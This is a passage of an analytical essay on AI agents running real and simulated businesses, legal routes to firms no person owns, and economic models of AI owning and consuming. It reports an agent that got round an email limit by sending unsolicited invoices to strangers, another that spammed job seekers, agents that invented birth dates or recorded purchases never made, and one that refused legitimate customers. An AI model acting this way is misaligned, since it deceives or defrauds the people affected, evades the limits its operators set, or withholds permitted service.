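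Lukas Petersson, who runs the AI safety startup Andon Labs, has made forecasts that are easier to check. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson said in June 2026 that AI was zero years from running a vending machine company, perhaps two from running something like Walmart (2028) and perhaps five from running health care (2031). Andon Labs' own experiments provide evidence on the first forecast.

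### Businesses that already have customers

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers online, haggle by email, restock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

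In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with about $15,500. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,200, and the best Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had $8,300. The record had been rising almost linearly, by about $822 a month. Andon Labs found that the best models work at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices.

The balance doesn't include the cost of running the AI. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, in a simulated year. At an assumed price of $20 per million, that would cost $1,200 to $2,000. The leader's balance would easily cover this, but a weaker model's would not.

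Andon Labs also installed a real vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. It lost money at first and later became profitable. Petersson told Lichtenberg that within six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson knows how the machine runs day to day, but he has an obvious interest in saying it does well, and he gave no sales or profit figures. AI researchers are also unusually forgiving customers for an AI-run business.

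A related agent, Vendo, had a harder time when about 25 Fortune journalists asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and didn't follow instructions in a forged letter from the hotel. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Patel would presumably run a hundred copies, but something would still have to keep track of their orders.

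Coordination has caused trouble at Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup that buys small digital businesses and puts a team of AI agents called Steve in charge of them. During a website update, a growth agent assigned the work to an engineering agent, which sent it back. This kept happening because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. The fix is encouraging, but Steve is still far from the firm Patel describes, which has practically no miscommunication.

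Skyfall announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million on a small business and try to double the business's revenue within six months. By November it owned three businesses. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at the first, while at the second it was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought the business. Steve had run the third for only a week.

All these figures come from Skyfall, which is promoting Steve as the world's first AI chief executive. Its press release describes the second business as stabilized after five years of decline, which is consistent with the 3% shortfall but more flattering. Skyfall measures the first business's growth over a quarter, although Steve had been in charge for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come earlier. The release also leaves out dollar amounts and profits, so readers can't tell whether the 127.7% growth in revenue started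 from a small base or cost more than it brought in.

### Starting from nothing

A new firm has to work out what to sell and persuade strangers to buy it, whereas a vending machine stands where people walk past, and Skyfall's businesses already had paying users when Steve started.

Andon Labs opened two physical businesses on these terms. It leased a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge. The café opened in mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. The article's full headline describes Mona as driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It is hard to tell from these figures which headline is right,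 because nobody separated the one-time costs of opening from the cost of an ordinary week.

Mona was good at getting the café open. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and set up accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, which made Mona lose track of older orders.

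The other business is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. The shop was also running at a loss when last reported.

Websites are cheaper to open, so Andon Labs could run more of them. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), released on December 5, 2026, three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the businesses ran for 77 hours from November 30, and each had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

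All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra won because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. An agent that had left its money in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability.

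Fable's results are more informative. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711, for a loss of $1,013. They spent roughly $155 per sale, and the average sale brought in $63. The worst of them, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales for a total of $338 and lost $503.

All of Fable's customers came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Faisal says about 4% is typical for ads managed by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same number of clicks, its revenue would have been about $1,640 and it would have almost broken even, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

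### Without the rule against spam

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test with far fewer rules. In August 2026, seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and 72 hours. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents' only income was $5 that one of them paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. Most of the agents chose to be inactive most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

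The busier agents behaved worse. One, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them offers to rewrite their résumés. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. Another agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to check people's published code for problems. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it got around the limit by having the payment company Stripe deliver invoices. It sent 50 of them, totaling $12,350, to people who had never ordered anything. It considered whether this was too aggressive, but concluded that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up a free sample. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

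If a few of those strangers had paid, the agent would have won the contest. It was instructed only to make money, and billing people for work nobody wanted can bring in money just as selling a useful product can. Human fraudsters also send such bills, and courts and payment companies exist partly to stop them. But Alexander's argument that a firm must serve its customers because it needs their money assumes that the customers meant to buy something.

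Bottleneck Labs' agents behaved much worse than those in MMM-Bench. This doesn't show that the later models are more honest, because Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and so removed the main opportunity to misbehave. Even so, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. An honest agent may therefore need more human help than a dishonest one, at least while websites require personal details that an AI doesn't have.

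Over three days, the seven agents also used about $2,800 worth of computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on everything else. Andon Labs didn't publish the computing costs for MMM-Bench, but at the same rate of $400 per agent, they would come to $6,000 for the fifteen businesses, compared with about $3,570 for all other spending. Patel expects computing to become the main cost of management, and for these tiny firms it may already be.

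### What people still did

None of these businesses ran without people.

| Business | What people still did |
|---|---|
| Stockholm café | Signed the lease, made the food and served customers |
| San Francisco shop | Worked in the shop; Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay |
| MMM-Bench | Supplied the money, accounts and software platform |
| Bottleneck Labs' test | Supplied the money, computers and accounts; stopped two agents |
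| Skyfall's businesses | Chose and bought them, set their goals and approved major decisions |

NextView, an investor in Skyfall, expected people to sign the legal paperwork, set up the first systems and file the taxes as well. Skyfall's owner also sets rules for what Steve may do alone. For example, Steve might issue refunds of up to $30 but have to ask before paying more. So Skyfall's offer to run startups "completely autonomously" needs some qualification.

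Better robots could take over the café work. But the law determines who can sign a lease, employ staff or answer for unpaid tax, so better models alone won't remove the need for somebody to do so. The law also determines whether such a firm could own itself.

People also supplied all the capital and kept the claim on any profit. These human owners oversaw their AI-run firms fairly closely. Andon Labs promised that, "for now", nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, and Bottleneck Labs intervened once complaints about spam arrived. An owner with a thousand such firms might not read the complaints. Close oversight currently puts these owners at little disadvantage, because they aren't competing with anyone who has stopped doing it.

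### What three days and $1,000 can show

A new business wouldn't be expected to recover its opening costs in 77 hours. It also has no time to win repeat customers, build a reputation or learn much about which advertisements work. The fifteen losses are therefore weak evidence that the same businesses would fail over a year.

The short test shows that an agent can go from an idea to a paid order within three days, which is a large part of starting a small online business. Fable's eleven sales at a rate of 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. With so few sales, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3%, but 4% would be surprising. Fable probably sells less well than experienced human advertisers, though part of the gap may come from comparing brand-new websites with established ones. Neon made one sale and Astra made none, which is too little data to tell which of the two sells better.

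Short tests can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Mona's orders went wrong partly because it no longer had earlier orders in its memory, a fault that might never appear in a three-day test. A simulated year is more likely to reveal such faults, but the simulated customers arrive without any advertising. That may be why one version of Astra made $15,000 in the simulation while its successor couldn't sell anything on the internet.

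Few tests compare AI agents with people at running a business. Stanciuc reports that Skyfall tested leading models on a simulated amusement park in late 2025 and found that human players ran it several times better. The Vending-Bench record has been rising by nearly $10,000 a year, so the gap may well have narrowed in the year since that test.

Progress outside simulations is harder to measure. Bottleneck Labs' agents found no customers in August, and Andon Labs' agents made 12 sales by early December, but the two tests used different models, budgets and rules. Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Fable's figures make that conclusion plausible for a small website, if computing costs are left out.

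These tests are much weaker evidence about the economy that Critch and Alexander describe. The tested firms sold snacks, coffee, funeral programmes and software, mostly to people, and bought their advertising and computing from large companies with human managers. No agent ran a mine or a chip factory. In a competitive version of the vending simulation, agents share a location and may trade with one another, but the customers are still simulated people buying snacks. Petersson's forecast of something like an AI-run Walmart is for 2028, and no AI agent has yet run anything on that scale.

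## Whether the law allows a firm that no person owns

In the 115-year example, people lose their majority of all wealth to firms with no human owner. Such firms need to exist as legal entities, because a program can't own a factory or enforce a contract in its own name. If the law requires every company to have a human owner, these firms can't exist unless someone evades or changes the law. The American law professor Shawn Bayern thinks existing law already makes such firms possible.

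### A company whose only member leaves

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses. An LLC is a legal person separate from its owners, who are called members. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court. A private document, the operating agreement, sets out how the LLC makes decisions, and the law gives members great freedom in writing it.

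*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. Suppose the founder of a vending-machine business wants to hand it over to a program.

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the machines and any rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She gives up her membership, and nobody replaces her.

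The program now makes the decisions, and the company supplies the legal powers that the program lacks. The program doesn't need to be very capable, but it should be able to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit will usually lose it. The founder could also put a lawyer on retainer before she leaves.

In the third step, the founder gives away the machines and everything they will ever earn, so few people may want to create a self-owned firm even if the law permits it. If she stays on as the only member, she can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the money whenever she likes.

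Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts wouldn't let an LLC carry on after its only member left. Under New York's statute, an LLC is an organization of "one or more persons" and dissolves when it has no members. Bayern replies that the same New York provision lists situations in which a company survives without members, so the definition can't settle the matter. Virginia's statute mentions companies that have no members when they start and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves.

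His reply is stronger for Virginia than for New York. A rule that lets a company survive while somebody finds a new owner is much narrower than permission to operate permanently without one. Both men were predicting what courts would do.

### Owners with no power

Bayern has another method that avoids this dispute. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and binds both to follow the program. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each company has a member, as the statute requires, and no person owns any part of either. This is like Alexander's circle of firms that own one another, except that no human owns the last 1%.

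Corporate law limits voting by companies that own each other's shares, because managers could use the arrangement to make themselves impossible to remove. LLC statutes usually contain no such limit. The two companies wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements require them to obey the program.

Human members can be equally powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join a company in which 990 of them must agree to any change. Any 11 could block a decision by not turning up, and he would pay 20 to vote no every time. A court looking for human owners would still find all 1,000 members.

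### Competition for registrations

Only one state has to allow firms that no person owns, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it registered. A company formed in a permissive state can therefore do business in a strict one.

Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, but Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, doubts that they would. LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that states and countries compete to sell company registrations and are reluctant to pass laws that would reduce sales, and that if one did act, founders would register in another. He finds this alarming because he expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, since the police would have nobody to arrest.

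LoPucki also tested corporate law. Bayern had thought corporations wouldn't work because their boards must consist of human beings. But Delaware's statute allows a corporation's charter to provide otherwise, so LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation with a charter that gave it no board and put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the charter, and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state still listed the corporation as in good standing. This is good evidence that the registry doesn't object to such a corporation, but weaker evidence that a judge wouldn't.

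### Organizations that already have no owners

Ownerless organizations are not new. A foundation has a purpose, some money and a board of people, but no shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The Cayman Islands let a foundation company continue without members, provided it has a supervisor. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. In 2022, the family that founded the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting shares into such a trust.

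Blockchain organizations such as the DAO replace the board with software that carries out the votes of people who hold the organization's digital tokens. Wyoming lets these organizations register as companies, but *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (Dilendorf Law Firm, 2021) explains that the state's LLC law applies to them. Their token holders are therefore closer to ordinary members than to the absent founder in Bayern's method.

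Creditors and people with a legal claim can sue any of these organizations or, in the case of a trust, its trustees. They differ more in who can change their course. The details vary from place to place, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Form | Who can redirect it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Its board, within the stated purpose; often a public supervisor | A court or supervisor, sometimes the board |
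| Purpose trust | Its trustees, within the purpose; a person appointed to enforce it can take them to court | A court, or the trustees if the terms allow |
| Blockchain organization registered as an LLC | Token holders, by voting | Token holders, a court or the state |
| Bayern's memberless LLC | Nobody inside it except the program | A court or the state |

Even an unregistered organization may be easier to redirect than its design suggests. In 2016 an attacker took about a third of the DAO's money. Most users of Ethereum, the network the DAO ran on, then agreed to change the network's records so investors could recover their money.

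A foundation that people control is not a self-owned firm. But an AI-run firm could have a foundation as its only shareholder, with a board that approved whatever the AI proposed. No person would own the profits, and nobody would have to persuade a judge that a company can exist without members. This seems more dependable than Bayern's route, though the board could stop approving the AI's proposals at any time.

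### American law in late 2026

State legislators have mostly dealt with whether an AI system can itself be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that it isn't one under current American law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists bans on AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and a bill that passed Oklahoma's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's governor signed another ban after the legislature adjourned in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed that state's bill as pending in June. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September, which would also stop people from using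 AI to avoid criminal liability.

A law that only denies personhood to AI would do little to stop Bayern's founder, because the legal person in his method is the company. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, for example, excludes AI systems but defines a person as a human being or any entity that state law recognizes as a legal person, so an LLC remains a person even if a program makes all its decisions. To close that gap, a state would have to restrict who may own or control a company. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends that kind of restriction, calling for control by natural persons (human beings).

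The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. Several states already recognize businesses governed by blockchain software, but Delaware's plan stands out because it specifically lets AI agents be managers, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

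The draft is much stricter about ownership than about management. An AIC must have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware company, and it dissolves if it has none. The member must keep it supplied with enough capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask a court to dissolve an AIC that runs short of capital, breaks the law or strays from its stated purpose. AICs may not go into banking, and the trial ends after 30 months.

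Bayern's first method would therefore fail, and so would the simplest version of his second, because one AIC may not be the member of another. But the ban appears to cover only direct ownership. Under the draft's wording, an ordinary Delaware LLC and an AIC could own each other, leaving no human owner. The committee that admits companies to the trial could refuse such a company, and the member would still have to name a human representative. A permanent law without such a committee would need a better definition of an owner.

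Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that if the law doesn't provide for businesses run by AI agents, those businesses will "migrate offshore" beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership behind it, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Delaware News reported that she had earlier told AI companies that "if you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be".

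That is the competition LoPucki described, in a state with nearly 2.3 million registered businesses. But the product Delaware offers requires an owner, which is weak evidence against his prediction of a race to no meaningful regulation. The evidence is weak because a founder who dislikes the conditions can still form an ordinary LLC.

None of this is law yet. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

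### What a hired person can satisfy

Many other rules require a human, but often only to provide a name and a signature. A company may need a human director, someone to receive legal papers and someone to open its bank account. An AI-run firm can pay people to fill all of these roles.

Directors must by law act in the company's interest and may not simply take orders from a shareholder. LoPucki says shareholders dominate directors anyway, and that a program in control of the voting shares could do the same by replacing any director who refused its orders. A hired director could still harm the program, for example by emptying a bank account they have authority over.

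Rules about beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, have often been easy to avoid, though they should be harder to satisfy by paying someone for the use of their name. LoPucki describes an experiment in which J. C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set companies up for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of those firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

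Banks were stricter. In an earlier test, Sharman approached 54 such firms and found 17 that would form a company without confirming his identity, but only two of those also offered an anonymous bank account. He did open an account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address. The bank's check was weak, but it still required a real person's licence.

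These experiments predate LoPucki's 2018 article, and the rules have since changed. From May 2018, American banks had to identify an individual with significant control over each company that opened an account. A senior manager could fill that role, so a firm without human owners could comply by hiring one. LoPucki thought a federal law requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners had almost no chance of passing, citing an estimate of 1% for an earlier version. Congress passed one in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the requirement.

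A firm will find it harder to hire a human to meet a legal requirement if the requirement puts that person's own money at risk. Many people would lend their name to a company for a few hundred dollars, but few would agree to keep adding capital whenever the company runs short, as Delaware's draft requires of an AIC's member. The firm could make a shell company the member instead, so the draft also requires applicants to prove that they have enough capital themselves.

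The strongest barrier is a court's power over property. A judge can freeze a company's account, order the sale of its machines or dissolve it, whether or not it has an owner. Somebody first has to notice a problem and bring a case, which is unlikely if the firm pays its bills and breaks no law. But a self-owned firm large enough to matter to the economy would need factories, power lines and land. Although Delaware would register a new corporation within an hour for $1,000 when LoPucki wrote, moving a chip factory out of a government's reach would take much longer.

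## Economic models in which AI agents own, save and consume

The models of job losses, saving and inequality described so far mostly treat AI as equipment that someone owns. An AI that ran a firm with no human owner would control an income, and how it used that income would affect everyone else. A few economists have built models in which AI systems take part in the economy alongside people. Anton Korinek, who argues that an economy needs no human demand, was presenting one by 2018.

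### One description for people and machines

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, imagines a visitor from another galaxy who watches people constantly check the black boxes they carry and can't tell which controls the other. The visitor would probably see two kinds of moderately intelligent entity living in symbiosis. Economics textbooks, by contrast, describe people as having preferences and machines as having a technology, and they call what people absorb consumption and what machines absorb investment.

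Korinek describes both in the same way. An entity absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself, and it supplies services such as labour. Its numbers follow a law of motion,

*N*′ = *G*(*x*) × *N*

where *N* is how many there are now, *N*′ how many there will be next period, and *G* a growth factor that depends on *x*, the amount each one absorbs. At subsistence, *G* is exactly 1. The machines don't have to be conscious for any of this to apply.

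Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works through a simple case with one good, a fixed amount of land *T*, and machines that can do any human job:

*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how productive each is. Suppose there are 300 units of land and α is one half. A person needs one unit of output per period to live. A machine does the same work and needs a quarter of a unit. The economy then settles at one of these points:

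| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Part that people absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| People | 400 | 800 | 600 | 67% |
| People and machines, half each | 278 | 2,617 | 932 | 30% |
| Machines | 0 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0% |

The last three rows lie on what Korinek calls the Malthusian frontier, the largest combinations of people and machines that the land can support permanently. Moving along it means transferring land between people and machines. From the second row to the last, output doubles and the number of people falls to zero.

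In the second row, a person's work earns only a quarter of what she needs, and land rent supplies the rest. The machines earn exactly enough to cover their upkeep. Korinek points out that this fits two legal arrangements equally well, one in which people own the machines and one in which the machines are "emancipated but broke".

The last row is the extreme case, in which machines produce only for machines. Korinek uses it to reject the "fallacy" that an economy needs people to provide demand. Von Neumann's model already implied that such an economy was possible. Korinek adds that the outcome depends on who owns the land.

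Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists ways machines could acquire resources. Within the market, they could start with some property and accumulate more by reinvesting, because they are more productive or more patient than humans. Outside the market, they could outwit people or use force. He notes that computer viruses already take resources without paying.

In Korinek's model, human wages and population shrink towards zero if machines keep getting more productive, unless one of three conditions holds. People survive if machines never acquire property, if machines don't use the scarce resources that human goods require, or if machines need some good that can't be made without human labour. The second condition looks doubtful because machines run on electricity, which is also needed to produce human goods.

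The model also assumes that the human population rises and falls with income, which is a poor description of rich countries, but this matters less than it seems. If the population stayed at 300, machines would raise each person's income from 1 unit to 1.25 if people owned all the land, but people would still earn too little to live on if they owned none.

### Oats and lunch

National accountants treat a farmer's lunch as final demand and a horse's oats as an intermediate good, although both feed a worker. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and he doesn't see why the two should differ in economic function.

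GDP depends on whether an AI counts as an employee. Suppose an AI-run firm sells households $100 of translation and uses $30 of electricity to produce it. That adds $100 to GDP, because the electricity is an intermediate good. If the AI counted as an employee who earned $30 and spent it on electricity, the electricity would be household consumption, and the total added to GDP would be $130, even though the servers did the same work.

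An AI's spending on energy, replacement chips and repairs is upkeep, the machine equivalent of subsistence. An AI might also spend money on a goal. If it bought a data centre to search for large prime numbers, simply because its training left it with that aim, the spending would be closer to luxury consumption than to subsistence. Filling the building with copies of itself would also be consumption if it wanted the copies for their own sake. Buying the building to earn money for its shareholders would be an investment, just as it would be for a human who bought it to rent out. Statisticians would record the purchase as investment in every case, so the accounts can't show whose ends it serves.

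The 4,800 machines on the frontier produce 1,200 units and use them all on upkeep, so their net output is zero by ordinary accounting. Someone who values the machines' existence for its own sake could call this a thriving economy of 4,800 consumers. Bostrom would call it a Disneyland with no children, meaning a rich society with nobody there to benefit.

Korinek divided US GDP for the second quarter of 2018 according to whether people or machines absorbed it. He assigned household consumption (68% of GDP) to people, investment (18%) to machines, and government spending (17%) to both. He thinks these figures greatly understate what machines absorb, because firms record most of it as intermediate goods. But the investment figure also overstates the machines' share, since it includes new houses and many servers that store people's personal photos.

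### What copying does to wages

The workers in the economy that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* are emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. They have human tastes, so they clearly count as consumers. They can also copy themselves cheaply. If a job pays $6 an hour and an emulation costs $5 an hour to run, somebody gains by making another copy, and this continues until the job pays about $5. Biological people can't live on such wages, so in Hanson's scenario they depend on investments in a very fast-growing economy.

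In Korinek's model, copying also drives machines' wages down to the cost of their upkeep. An AI that owned nothing except itself would therefore be little threat to human wealth as long as anyone could copy it. It would earn more than its upkeep only if it could limit the copying or, as Korinek considers possible, if it was clever enough to keep some of the gains from its work. The larger danger to people is AI ownership of things that can't be copied.

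### Owning everything and consuming nothing

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches the machine-only outcome without giving machines any property. People own the firms and the electricity. Each firm runs a machine whose software divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people.

Suppose each machine makes 3 units of output per period, and an efficient machine uses 1 unit to replace itself and leaves 2 for people. A software error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and leaves 1.9 for people. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both get the same electricity, and after 50 generations the faulty machine has about 117 descendants. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the faulty machine becomes worthless, firms give it little electricity and its line dies out.

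The main result covers the cases in between, where buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some error. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the error, only one equilibrium is stable. In that equilibrium the machines make only more machines, so people consume nothing even though they still own everything.

Buyers can't stop small deviations. Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 either way, and the chance of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at that limit. Buyers scrap any machine that reads above 1.1, since an efficient machine never can. They catch only 0.5% of machines that make 1.01 copies, so that line still grows by about 0.5% a generation. Once it has taken over, a line that makes slightly more copies can do the same.

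This depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time and its line would die out. The proof excludes that case by assuming that the likelihood of an error never jumps. Ely and Szentes's phrase "even the slightest departure" from perfect transparency is therefore a little too strong.

The final equilibrium also requires people to give their electricity away. Machines and power both cost nothing at that point, so firms break even by running machines that produce nothing for anyone. The model assumes that electricity has no other use, but a household that could heat its home with it would be unlikely to give it away.

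*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed an earlier draft for finally modeling such claims properly, and suggested changes that might soften the result. Rising costs could slow machines that mostly reproduce. People could offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying the faulty ones they detect. Greedy machines might also grow at the expense of other machines instead of people.

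Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, look at machines that need people's help. Copies of one AI model share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can stop them all. Being helpful slows a model's spread in normal times, but if people first restart the systems that have served them well, it also helps the model survive such a failure. Natural selection can therefore favour helpfulness.

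The protection weakens when people can't tell which systems were helpful, or when AIs learn to restart themselves. Checking also takes effort, and everyone benefits from the results, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. AIs may also remain somewhat helpful, but not enough to stop the human population from falling. But in this model, AIs that can't restart themselves at all can't drive people to extinction, because they become more exposed to failures as the human population shrinks. Lo and Zhao assume that AI activity harms people when it doesn't help them, so they don't explain the harm.

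### Two economies side by side

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe what they call a dual economy, in which AIs control their own earnings and buy machines and computers, while people keep what they own. Even if AIs respect human property, the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people may then fall again, because new fortunes no longer go to people. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether foreigners or AIs receive the profits.

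The framework leaves out saving and preferences by design, so it can't be used to work out what the AIs buy. The claim that the human share shrinks also needs more support. In the framework's scenario, people run their own capital with human labour and AI tools, and fall behind. If people could hire the best AIs and reinvested as much as the AIs that own capital did, nothing in the framework would make the human share fall.

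People might instead refuse to deal with the AIs. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people and one AI, which offers far better services but spends its money only on itself. In one equilibrium, the two people buy only from each other, because a dollar spent with the AI never comes back to them.

Suppose two neighbours buy services from each other with the same dollar, so each gets it back every second round. If each service is worth 1 and the future counts for 1% less each round, keeping the dollar in circulation is worth about 50, and a person should buy from the AI only if a single purchase is worth more than that. But if a thousand people pass their dollars round in a circle, each dollar takes a thousand rounds to return, and nobody would turn down a better service from the AI to keep it circulating. Two people can therefore protect their income by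 continuing to buy from each other, but a country probably couldn't without a rule against buying from AIs.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a broader version of the result, in which weaker agents buy nothing from much more powerful ones in equilibrium and gain nothing from their existence. This future is disappointing but fairly safe, provided the powerful agents don't want the weaker ones' land or electricity.

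### A town of savers

The theories have to assume how AIs would handle money. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, run by 100 agents built on language models. The agents worked, shopped and owned businesses, and the researchers could trace every rupee through 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

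Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen AI agents. Almost two weeks later, those agents still had 96.7% of the money. They compare this with human households, which typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, although human studies often follow people for months.

Businesses also kept money. With twelve times as many tourists, revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages hardly differed. Agents changed the prices of only 0.3% of menu items. In a typical run, they used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions, so they may mostly have overlooked the tool rather than decided against using it.

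These agents saved far more than people do, as we would expect of AI owners if the argument about reinvestment is right. But they left the money idle, so they resemble the satisfied owners on Imas's island more than self-owned firms that put every dollar into new machines. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, while removing the agents' memories made no detectable difference. The 96.7% is therefore a result for one model playing a townsperson, and a developer could presumably train another to spend or invest.

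### How closed an agent market should be

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how separate agent markets should be from the human economy. They call such a market a sandbox economy and classify it by whether it was designed or emerged on its own, and by its permeability, or how easily events on one side affect the other. They expect that, by default, a large and permeable market will emerge unplanned.

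Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly that permeability could allow contagion. Automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and AI agents could cause something similar across many more markets. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could contain some of the damage. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed market would be useless to people. Such a market would be a decoupled economy, created deliberately. Even with a separate currency, agents would still use the same electricity supply as people.

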